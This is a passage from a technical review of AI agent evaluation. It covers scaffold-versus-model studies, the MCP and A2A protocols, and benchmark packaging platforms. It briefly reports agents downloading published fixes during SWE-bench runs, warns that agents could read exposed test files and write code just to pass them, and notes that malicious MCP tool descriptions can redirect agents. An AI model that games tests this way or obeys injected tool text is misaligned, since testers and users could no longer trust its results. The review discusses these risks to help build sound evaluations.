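The logs show plausible reasons for the gains. In the minimal scaffold, the agent often reached a reasonable fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full scaffold's checks caught failed edits and test commands that had tested nothing. Better scaffolds could also cost less. GPT-5.4's runs cost $34 in the minimal scaffold and $23 in the full one.

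But the study's design favoured a high ratio, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the 7.8 figure applies generally. They picked the three models because they were almost level on a public coding leaderboard, with scores from 44.6 to 45.4, and they made the minimal scaffold deliberately bare. A user is more likely to choose between something like the improved and full scaffolds. Moving from the improved scaffold to the full one added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6.

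The reversals are also less secure than they look. There are nine ways to compare two of the models on two of the scaffolds, and the models' order reversed in six. Three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts.

### Evidence that models matter more

Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, three times per combination. Each model ran in Terminus-2 and in its own maker's scaffold (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). They fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences in benchmark difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effects spanned 0.451 across models and 0.087 across scaffolds, so the range for models was 5.2 times as wide.

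The comparison is slightly uneven because it covered eight models but only four scaffolds, and a larger group tends to have a wider range. If models and scaffolds varied equally, though, this would make the range for models only about 40% wider. The choice of models affects the comparison much more. They ranged from GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, to Claude Opus 4.6, so a large model effect was almost certain. The study also doesn't show how Claude would perform in Codex, since each company's scaffold ran only that company's models.

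On Harbor-Index, the same team's set of 82 hard tasks, the scaffold made more difference to the leading models. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% of the tasks in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 in Terminus-2 scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. These were single runs, and the 8.5-point gap for GPT-5.5 is only seven tasks. Terminus-2 has no built-in image or web tools, which accounts for part of the difference.

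*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The study ran 53,100 attempts in November 2026. Among the 11 models that ran in every scaffold, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variance, the scaffold for 0.36% and the interaction between them for 4.0%. The scaffolds' average scores ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%.

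Even here, the order of the top models depended on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. The 95.7% figure mostly reflects the gap between the strongest and weakest models in the study, so it is of little use for choosing between these two.

The ranking of the scaffolds also depended on the scoring rules. Many of the tasks require the agent to name the files it relied on. In the restaurant task, GPT-6.1 Sol failed eight of nine attempts in Codex only because it left out a source, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored all the tasks without the criteria on sources and outdated information, Codex rose from fourth to first. OpenClaw, which several of the researchers maintain, had the highest average under the original rules, but led Pi by only 0.01 points.

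Wang and colleagues tested five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, running each combination three times. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, and the interaction between the two for 12%. The other 18% was variation between runs, which the repeated runs let them measure separately. No scaffold was best for every model and kind of task.

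### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

A difference between scaffolds means little if running the same scaffold twice produces a difference just as large. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested this by running seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold with one command-line tool, and then repeating many of the runs unchanged. They cut off the agents' internet access after early runs in which 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix.

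On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. Scaffolds could still affect scores despite the equal percentages, because a better scaffold could turn failures into passes, while a rerun changes outcomes in both directions. Liu and Han therefore also compared pass rates, using four of the models on 445 other tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

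There were clear exceptions with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, where OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is how OpenCode handles replies that exceed the length limit. Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended with a cut-off reply, and all but one of these failed. With a higher limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This fits the explanation, but chance could also have produced an increase of that size ($p = 0.076$).

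With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs. On the larger set, the model's scores in the two scaffolds were within 2 points of each other. A user who chose OpenCode because of the DeepSeek result on hard tasks could lose 8 points by using it with Qwen.

At least once, a single run would have misled Liu and Han about how much the scaffold mattered. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

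The cost of a run sometimes differed more than the score. When GLM-5.3-Flash ran the hard tasks, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in the pass rate. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode.

### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models explains most of the disagreement. The table shows the same decomposition for several groups of models. Koc and colleagues report the results for their 11 models and for their top five, and the other rows are calculated from the published scores. The interaction column includes random variation, and some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

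| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, chosen as nearly level | 3 | 3% | 88% | 10% |
| Koc and colleagues | 11 | 5 | 96% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Koc and colleagues | top 5 | 5 | 66% | 17% | 18% |
| Koc and colleagues | top 4 | 5 | 15% | 47% | 39% |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Yao and colleagues | 8, without the two run locally | 7 | 31% | 28% | 41% |

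The fifth model in the ShellBench ranking, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, was 11 points behind the fourth. Leaving it out cuts the model's share from 66% to 15%, although the scaffolds and tasks are the same. Picking models because their scores are close makes a small model share almost inevitable, so the 15% is not a better estimate than the 96%. The higher figure is relevant to someone deciding whether to pay for a leading model instead of a small one, and the lower to someone choosing among the leading models.

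The choice of scaffolds matters in the same way, because scores have less room to differ when all the scaffolds are reasonably good. Zhang and colleagues included a deliberately bare scaffold, whereas Liu and Han used three that people already use for real work.

Chance may also explain some of the reported gaps. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once and found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst scaffolds for nine of their ten models. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten reruns of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations above 1.5. If seven scaffolds were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst would still differ by about 4 points on average. Chance could explain much of a 5-point gap, but not Qwen's 39-point gap.

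The quality of the adapter that connects a scaffold to a benchmark can affect the score more than the scaffold's design does. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

The length of the tasks probably matters too. A scaffold does more in a run of a hundred steps than in one of three, and the benchmarks in the study by Shi and colleagues include the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond. Wang and colleagues found their largest scaffold effect when agents had to search patient histories too long to read at once, where the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variance. But length can't explain the whole disagreement. Annotators expected all of Liu and Han's hard tasks to take a person more than an hour, and no scaffold was consistently better on them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which found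 the largest scaffold effect of all, 91 of the 100 tasks were estimated to take an hour or less.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues argue that the dispute will still matter as models get better at managing their own memory and recovering from their own mistakes. Even if a model makes fewer errors, the scaffold determines what happens after one. They also point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved.

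Measurements are mixed on whether stronger models are less affected by the scaffold. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But the strongest model they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by 9 points in how often it completed every part of a task. In ShellBench, the five best models had a median gap of 9.9 points between their best and worst scaffolds, compared with 6.2 for all 11. On Harbor-Index, the three strongest models gained the most from their makers' scaffolds, while several weaker ones did slightly better in Terminus-2. The weaker models ran in Claude Code, which another company designed, so the difference may reflect how well each model suited the scaffold more than how capable it was.

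Training can fit a model to a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on recordings from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The scores differ because the Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

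The Standard harness is not tailored to any one company's models, and ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% score with it as the figure to compare with other models. That score may understate what Astra can do, since the model has to work without features that its maker designed for it. The 99.9% score with the Provider Adapter is better evidence of what Astra can do with those features, and so of what users who have them might get. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true with the Provider Adapter but not with the Standard harness.

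The 37-point difference does not reflect progress over time, because both scores date from the same day. Comparing the 99.9% with another model's Standard score would also be unfair, because only Astra would benefit from its maker's context management.

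## Protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other

A scaffold often has to reach tools or agents that somebody else built, and MCP and A2A standardise the messages it uses to do so. They do not standardise what a tool does, how the scaffold presents it to the model or how a remote agent carries out a job. Two tests can therefore follow the same protocol correctly and still produce different scores.

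MCP names its versions by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, in March 2026.

### An MCP exchange, message by message

Suppose a test asks an agent to find the cheapest train from Ghent to Cologne on 3 March 2027. The timetable is available through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to agents. The scaffold contains an MCP client, which sends the model's requests to the server and brings back the replies. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every message to follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for writing requests and replies as structured text. Each request has an ID, which the reply repeats.

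Before July 2026, a client and server opened a connection with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and exchange lists of the optional features they supported. The current version removes the handshake and instead includes the protocol version and the client's features in every request. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) team, developers had asked for servers that were more reliable and easier to scale. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, because it doesn't need information from earlier requests.

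The client can ask in advance which versions and features the server supports, or it can send a request without asking. If the server does not support the requested version, it returns an error listing the versions it does support. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation, a client requests version 1900-01-01 and the server lists 2026-07-28 and 2025-11-25. The client should then retry with a version both sides support, or report the failure to the user.

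Next, the client sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The invented rail server offers `search_trains`, which takes two stations and a date. The scaffold puts this information in the model's prompt.

The model asks for a search, and the client sends this request:

```json
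{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_trains",
    "arguments": {"from": "Ghent", "to": "Cologne", "date": "2027-03-03"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the server's possible replies. If the search works, the server returns a result with ID 7, marked "complete", that lists trains and fares. If the server needs more information, such as the passenger's age, it marks the result "input_required". The client then sends the call again with the answer and a new ID.

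A server can return two kinds of error. If the model asks for a date in the past, the server returns a tool execution error, which is an ordinary result with an error flag and an explanation. The client should show this to the model so that it can correct the date. If the model asks for a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error, which has a numerical code. The client can choose whether to show the model a protocol error, because models are less likely to be able to fix one.

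Removing the handshake also changed how servers keep track of unfinished work. A server handling a half-completed booking, for example, now returns an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. The MCP team found that this worked better than storing the information in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. But if the scaffold drops the identifier when it summarises older steps, the agent can no longer find the booking. A benchmark that moves its server to the new version may therefore become easier or harder even if the tasks stay the same.

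### An A2A exchange

If the agent instead asks a travel company's agent to plan the journey, it first fetches the company's agent card, a file that describes the remote agent. *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*, a guide from the agent software company Mastra, explains that the card has a fixed address on the travel company's domain and that a client can read it without logging in. A sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both protocols, lists the agent's name, version and skills, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the addresses where it accepts messages. It also states that the agent can stream updates but cannot send push notifications.

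The client then sends a message asking for the journey plan. The message has its own ID and one or more parts, which can be text, files or structured data. For anything longer than a quick reply, the remote agent opens a task and gives it an ID. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a task as the basic unit of work.

The client uses that ID to follow the task. It can check the status periodically or keep a connection open to receive updates. While the remote agent is planning, the status is "working". The remote agent may pause to ask which day the traveller wants to return. Version 1.0 added a way to list tasks, such as all those still running in one conversation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a client that lost its task IDs before then could not recover the work.

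When the task is finished, the remote agent returns an artifact, in this case the itinerary. A task can also fail, or the client can cancel it.

A tester sees much less of the work in an A2A exchange than in an MCP exchange. With MCP, the model under test chooses each tool call, and the scaffold can record them all. In an A2A exchange, the remote agent has its own model, scaffold and tools, and it does not have to share its internal memory. If the remote agent returns a wrong answer, the trajectory may show only the request, some status updates and that answer. The score also depends on the remote agent, which its owner could change between runs.

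A2A messages can use several formats for calls between programs over a network, including JSON-RPC and gRPC. These formats report errors differently. For example, a client that asks about a task that does not exist gets the status "NOT_FOUND" over gRPC and the code −32001 over JSON-RPC. Mastra, a company that has built only the JSON-RPC version, predicts that such mismatches will cause the earliest compatibility bugs, because a client written for one format may not recognise the other's errors.

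### Which protocols compete

IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, a month before Google launched A2A. IBM designed it to let agents built with different software exchange messages through ordinary web requests, and used it in its agent platform, BeeAI. A2A did nearly the same job, so developers had little reason to support both.

An open-source community developed the Agent Network Protocol to let agents on the open internet find and trust each other without any prior arrangement between their owners. An agent proves its identity with a decentralised identifier, which does not depend on a central registry, and two agents can negotiate the format of their messages. The protocol competes with A2A in discovery and messaging, but it also covers identity, which A2A mostly leaves to existing web security.

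The organisations behind MCP and A2A describe them as serving different layers. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) calls MCP the vertical layer, between an agent and its tools, and A2A the horizontal layer, between agents. This describes most current use reasonably well, but a developer can also put an entire agent behind an MCP tool, so that it appears to the calling model as just a slow tool. MCP's optional Tasks extension lets the client check on a long job by its ID, much as A2A does. The two protocols are therefore alternatives for delegating a single job to a single agent.

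| Protocol | Purpose | Origin | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connect an agent to tools and data | Anthropic, November 2024 | Agentic AI Foundation project |
| A2A | Let one agent delegate work to another | Google, April 2025 | Agentic AI Foundation project |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Exchange messages between agents | IBM, March 2025 | Part of A2A since August 2025 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Let agents find and trust each other on the open internet | Open-source community | Not an Agentic AI Foundation project |
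| Agent Name Service | Confirm who runs an agent | Draft specification, 2025 | Linux Foundation project |

The Agent Name Service links each agent to a domain name that its operator owns and records the registration in a public log, according to *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* from It's FOSS. A system that receives a request can then check who sent it, but must still determine separately what the agent may do. The service does not compete with A2A's messaging.

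### How the protocols came under one foundation

In June 2025, two months after launching A2A, Google gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. In August, IBM's team stopped developing the Agent Communication Protocol separately and joined A2A. Anthropic kept control of MCP until December 2025, when it transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. The A2A project announced on 27 August 2026 that it had also joined the Agentic AI Foundation.

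MCP and A2A share a foundation but remain separate specifications. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists both, alongside Open Responses (a common format for calling models) and OpenEnv (a set of environments for training agents). Hosting the protocols together reduces the risk that one company will change a protocol to suit its own products. But the foundation is not a formal standards body like ISO, so both protocols remain de facto standards.

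MCP's developers had begun to formalise its governance before the transfer. The November 2025 version came with a written governance structure and rules for working groups, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog. It also introduced tiers for the official software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Each tier has its own requirements for features and maintenance.

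The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog for July adds a rule that features must stay available for at least twelve months after the maintainers mark them for removal. On 11 November 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team moved to a fixed schedule of two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. The Core Maintainers help decide which proposals go into each release, and any that are not ready wait for the next one.

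A regular schedule makes changes easier to plan for, but not everyone changes at once. The official TypeScript SDK supports the July version, but its client still performs the 2025 handshake by default, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, and developers have to switch the new version on. With the "auto" setting, the client checks what the server supports and uses either the old or the new style, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*. Two testers using the same SDK release and the same server can therefore use different versions of MCP if their client settings differ.

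A2A has a similar overlap between versions. *A2A Protocol*, documentation from the search and agent software company Vectara, describes one service that publishes separate cards for A2A 0.3 and A2A 1 at different addresses. A client that knows only one address will find only that version.

The MCP team reports nearly half a billion downloads a month for its best-supported SDKs, which is strong evidence that developers use the protocol. But automated systems often download the same library for every build, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of users.

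A2A's figures are harder to interpret, because a company can support a protocol without running anything on it. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier. In November, Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

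*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, from the API directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers with an agent card, and 258 of the cards (61%) conform to version 1.0.0. APIs.io also describes most published cards as "not actually A2A", which contradicts that count. Even if the count is right, 39% of the cards do not meet the current specification, so a client that follows it strictly may fail to connect to those agents.

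### What a compliant test leaves open

MCP requires every client and server to support the basic messages, the version rules and the standard patterns for exchanging messages. Most other features, including tools, are optional. Two tests can differ even when the server offers tools.

**Tool descriptions.** The server's developer writes each tool's description, and the model relies on it to decide when to use the tool. "Find trains" and "Find trains, with fares in euros, up to 180 days ahead" are both valid, but the second makes it clearer that the tool can find the cheapest fare. The client can also change tool names. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the client should distinguish them, for example by adding the server's name. The same tool may then be called `rail_search` in one scaffold and something else in another.

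**Server versions.** Each request must include the protocol version, but the server does not have to report its own software version, and the protocol does not check that a reported version is correct. A log can therefore record that two runs used MCP 2026-07-28 without recording that the rail server changed its descriptions between them.

**Live data.** The right answer to the example task changes as train fares change. A tester can record responses and replay them, but then the agent can only make calls that have been recorded. Alternatively, the scorer can look up the current answer when it marks the run, though the fare may have changed in the minutes since the agent searched.

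**Permissions.** A server may show different tools to different users. For example, a tester logged in as an administrator might see a tool for cancelling bookings that a tester with an ordinary account does not. MCP also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. In an automated test with thousands of calls, testers have to replace that person with a rule, such as approving every call, and the choice of rule affects what the agent can do.

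Optional features can change which tools a server offers. The MCP team's draft extension for transferring files, published on 10 November 2026, says that if a client does not support the extension, the server should hide the tool that needs it or offer an alternative. Two compliant clients with the same permissions could then get different tools from the same server.

Another optional feature, sampling, lets a server request text from the client's model. The July version marks it for eventual removal and suggests that servers contact a model provider directly. Suppose the rail server uses a model to summarise its search results. With sampling, the model under test might write that summary. Without sampling, another company's model could, and part of the score would then depend on a model that the test report does not name.

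In the July version, a client that loses its connection during a call has to send the call again as a new request to get an answer. If the server had already booked the train before the connection failed, the agent may end up with two bookings. Servers can be built to detect the repeated request, but not every server will do so.

### One model, two compliant set-ups

The rule on protocol errors alone can produce a large difference between two scores. In a hypothetical test of 100 rail questions, a model calls `find_trains` in 20 of them when the tool's name is `search_trains`. The server correctly returns a protocol error each time.

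In set-up X, the scaffold shows the error to the model, which reads the tool list again and corrects the name. In set-up Y, the scaffold treats a protocol error as a fault in the software and ends the run. MCP permits both policies. Suppose the model answers 75% of the questions correctly whenever it reaches the right tool. It then scores 75% in set-up X. In set-up Y it reaches the tool in only 80 questions, so it scores

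$$0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.60,$$

or 60%. The 15-point gap has nothing to do with the model, the questions, the server or the version of MCP, which are identical.

Models do make this kind of mistake, as Yao and colleagues found with Qwen3.8-27B in the Goose scaffold. MCP leaves the error policy to the testers, so they would have to agree on one to make the two scores comparable.

### Experiments on protocols and tool use

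*Which LLM Multi-Agent Protocol to Choose?* (2025) introduced ProtocolBench, a controlled comparison of A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol, the Agent Network Protocol and a research protocol called Agora. It measures task success, delay, the amount of data sent and how well a group of agents recovers when some fail. In a scenario where agents worked through a queue of requests, the total time to finish varied by up to 36.5% between protocols, and the average delay differed by about 3.5 seconds.

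A difference of that size matters in any test with a time limit, but it is less clear that the protocols themselves caused it. Each one runs through particular software, and a slow library can make a well-designed protocol perform badly. The results are also dated, because IBM's protocol has since become part of A2A and A2A has released version 1.0.

Benchmarks of MCP tool use compare models while keeping the protocol the same, so they cannot show whether MCP itself raises or lowers scores. They do show how test-makers deal with changing data.

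*MCP-Universe* (2025) connects models to 11 real MCP servers for tasks such as navigation and financial analysis. When a task's correct answer changes over time, the scorer looks up the current one. GPT-5 scored highest, at about 44%. *MCPMark* (2025) starts each of its 127 tasks from a prepared state, such as a particular set of files or database records, and checks the final state with a script. GPT-5 passed about 53% of the tasks on an average attempt, but passed only 34% of them on all four attempts.

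The gap between 53% and 34% means the model passed many tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, although each attempt began from the same state. A tester who ran each task once on two versions of a server could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the versions. The scores are for models from 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of how the wording of a server's tool descriptions affects agents. It examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found that more than half of the descriptions did not clearly state the tool's purpose. Adding the missing information raised task success by a median of about 6 percentage points, but agents also took about two-thirds more steps, and performance got worse in roughly one case in six.

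A 6-point change is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The extra steps would also matter, because a tester who limits the number of steps might see less of the benefit, or none. A test report that names only the server therefore omits the tool list, which can affect both the score and the cost. Another team needs that list exactly as the model saw it to repeat the test.

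### Why implementations need their own tests

The protocols leave many security duties to the developers of clients and servers. An MCP server must check the arguments it receives, control access and limit how often clients can call its tools. A client must treat a server's claims about how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The specification cannot force developers to meet these requirements.

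Tool descriptions and results pose a risk because they become part of the model's prompt. A malicious server could send correctly formatted messages containing text intended to redirect the agent. The agent's response depends on both the model and the scaffold, so testers need to test them together.

Identity poses a similar problem in A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned agent card "a suggestion". Version 1.0 of the protocol lets an operator sign the card cryptographically, so that a client can verify who issued it and detect changes, but this protects the client only if it checks the signature.

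Conformance tests catch some faults by sending an implementation a set of messages and checking its replies. MCP's maintainers use them to rate the official SDKs, and the Model Context Protocol blog reports a 100% pass rate for version 1.0 of the Ruby SDK. That is good evidence that the SDK forms and reads messages correctly. The tests do not cover the tools that developers build with the SDK. A missing access check in one of those tools could let an agent cancel another passenger's booking with a valid request.

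## Packaging a benchmark so that any agent can run it

MCP lets an agent find and call a benchmark's tools, but it does not define how to start a task, restore its starting state or collect a score. Benchmark-makers handle these steps differently, so a tester often has to write an adapter, which is code that translates a benchmark or agent from one interface to another. Several projects offer a shared format to reduce this work. But converting a benchmark can change its scores, because the adapter may alter the task or the new sandbox may have different limits.

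### Counting the connections

Shi and colleagues compare two ways of connecting $m$ benchmarks to $n$ agents. Developers must write $m \times n$ connections if they link each agent to each benchmark separately, but only $m + n$ if everything connects to one shared interface. For Harbor's 22 agents and a round 80 benchmarks, the shared interface reduces the total from 1,760 to 102, and each new benchmark needs one adapter instead of 22.

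Some of the saving disappears when each platform has its own format. With four platforms, developers have to connect every benchmark and every agent four times. If all four accepted the same benchmark format, developers would package each benchmark once and write one connector per platform, but they would still have to connect every agent to each platform.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Connections |
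|---|---|---|
| Every agent connects directly to every benchmark | 80 × 22 | 1,760 |
| One platform | 80 + 22 | 102 |
| Four platforms with separate formats | 4 × (80 + 22) | 408 |
| Four platforms that accept one benchmark format | 80 + 4 + (4 × 22) | 172 |

These totals exaggerate the work, since nobody needs to run every agent on every benchmark. They also count all connections as equally difficult, but *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) shows how much benchmarks differ in what they require. SWE-bench needs a small container for each task. WebArena, a test of web browsing, needs working websites that all its tasks share. OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, needs a complete operating system and more than 20 gigabytes of memory per agent.

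### The reset and step calls

Many of the shared formats borrow from Gym, an interface that researchers use to train AI systems by trial and error. Gym reduces a task to two main calls. `reset` puts the environment into its starting state and returns the first observation, and `step` carries out one action and returns the result. A test then needs only a short loop:

```python
obs, info = task.reset(seed=7)
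done = False
while not done:
    action = agent.choose(obs)
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = task.step(action)
    done = terminated or truncated
```

Suppose the task is to delete the duplicate photos in a folder. `reset` returns a list of 12 files, and another tester who uses the same seed starts with the same 12. The agent chooses a file to delete, and `step` deletes it and returns the new list. The reward stays at 0 until the agent deletes the last duplicate, when `step` returns a reward of 1 and sets `terminated` to true. If the agent reaches a limit of 20 steps first, `truncated` becomes true instead, so the tester can tell a finished task from one that ran out of steps.

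`step` makes the agent wait for each action to finish, even though an agent whose web search takes three seconds could use that time to plan or start another search. Lacoste and colleagues point out that some benchmarks, including GAIA2, require agents to manage several operations at once, which the basic Gym loop does not allow.

### CUBE

CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments) combines Gym with MCP to solve this problem. The agent finds and calls tools through MCP, which lets it start one call before another has finished. The platform running the test uses Gym-style calls to reset the task, evaluate the result and clean up. A benchmark's author writes the environment once in Python, and CUBE generates a version that other programs can reach over a network. The design has four layers.

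The **task** layer covers a single task, including the calls described above. It can also supply privileged information, such as the correct answer or the scorer's source code, to help a judge model work out why an agent failed. The platform must keep this information out of the agent's prompt. Every benchmark comes with default tools, which researchers can replace. Two teams can therefore run the same CUBE benchmark with different browser tools, and readers need to know which tools each team used before comparing their scores.

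The **benchmark** layer lists the available tasks, starts them and manages anything they share. For example, it can start WebArena's websites once and use them for many tasks. Each task gets its own address where an agent can reach it.

The **package** layer standardises installation. The author declares what the benchmark needs, such as a container or a virtual machine, and the tester chooses whether to run it on a local computer, a cloud service or a research cluster. Each package must also include a few debug tasks and a scripted agent that can solve them. The tester runs the script and checks that it earns a reward of 1.0. If it doesn't, the package or the machine is faulty, and the tester learns this without paying for model calls. The script tests only the debug tasks, and it cannot show whether the scorer accepts wrong answers. A separate stress test checks that tasks running at the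 same time do not interfere with each other.

The **registry** is a searchable catalogue of each benchmark's hardware needs, licences and deployment method. It does not store the benchmarks themselves. When an author registers a benchmark, the registry automatically checks that it complies with the standard.

Lacoste and colleagues aimed to reach a critical mass of benchmarks by the end of 2026, though they did not say how many that would be. When they published the CUBE proposal in March, nine of the more than 300 agent benchmarks they counted used it. At least two later projects chose their own interfaces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the proposal in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* but connect 23 benchmarks to nine agent frameworks through their own protocol. AgentCompass, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also has its own interface. Two projects are too few to measure adoption,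 but CUBE needs platforms like these to adopt it.

### Harbor's task format

A Harbor task consists of an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. The solution has much the same purpose as CUBE's scripted agent. If the reference solution fails the tests, the fault is probably in the task, the solution or the machine.

The format can change what a benchmark measures. Many older benchmarks ask a model a question and score its reply. In Harbor, an agent typically writes the answer to a file, and it may be able to run code first. Shi and colleagues found that models scored much higher this way on Reasoning Gym, a set of automatically generated puzzles, than when asked for an immediate answer. The puzzles and scoring rules were the same, but the agent could write a program to solve them.

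Harbor gives each task its own container, which suits software repairs but not benchmarks whose tasks share a running service. Lacoste and colleagues say this is why Harbor's catalogue did not include WebArena or OSWorld in March 2026.

Some other benchmarks must be changed to run in Harbor. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, includes a tool that lets the agent try out its work as a user would. Harbor has no separate, protected place to run this tool, so the adapter runs it in the agent's environment and copies the unzipped test files there. An agent might find these files and write code just to pass the tests.

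### What the other platforms standardise

Lacoste and colleagues also compare CUBE with several other platforms. AgentBeats, from the University of California, Berkeley, turns each benchmark into a judge agent that gives tasks to the agent under test. OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, and NVIDIA's NeMo Gym mainly provide environments for training. Exgentic translates between the interfaces that agents and benchmarks already use. CUBE's designers are promoting their own platform, so their account of the other platforms' gaps may not be neutral, although some of them also work on Exgentic.

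*AgentCompass* (AgentCompass Team, 2026) describes a platform that separates the benchmark, the scaffold and the environment so that testers can change one without rewriting the others.

| Platform | What it standardises | What it cannot host or leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBeats | Messages between the judge agent and the agent under test, through A2A and MCP | Agents without A2A support need a wrapper |
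| OpenEnv | Gym-style calls to environments, which developers share through Hugging Face | Users have to set up shared services themselves, and it does not manage virtual-machine snapshots |
| NeMo Gym | How the scaffold, environment and model work together in large training runs | It does not focus on making benchmarks portable to other platforms |
| Exgentic | Translation between existing interfaces | It does not set a format for new benchmarks |
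| AgentCompass | The form in which benchmarks supply tasks and scaffolds return results | Its built-in benchmarks do not include WebArena or OSWorld |

Despite the last row, AgentCompass may be able to run those two benchmarks. Its environments can be local processes, containers or machines in a cluster, and the team may simply not have written the adapters.

Some of the platforms could be used together. An AgentBeats judge could run a CUBE benchmark through a small connector, and CUBE's plans included connectors for NeMo Gym and OpenEnv. But a tester who combines platforms has more adapters to check. With AgentBeats, the tester may also see little of how the agent worked, as in any A2A exchange.

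AgentCompass lets each benchmark specify where scoring takes place. The scorer can check an answer without an environment, in the agent's own workspace or in a fresh environment. In a software task, using a fresh environment means applying the agent's changes to a clean copy of the code, so that anything else the agent left behind, such as an extra software library, doesn't affect the tests.

Using one platform does not guarantee that scores will match published ones. The AgentCompass Team ran seven models three times each on eight benchmarks and compared the averages with official scores where these existed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official result on DeepSearchQA, a web research benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 15 points above its official result on SWE-bench Pro in the OpenHands scaffold. The team suggests that different scaffold versions or benchmark-specific changes may be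 responsible. Because the original testers may have used different settings, the comparison can't show whether AgentCompass's adapters are faithful.

### Parity experiments

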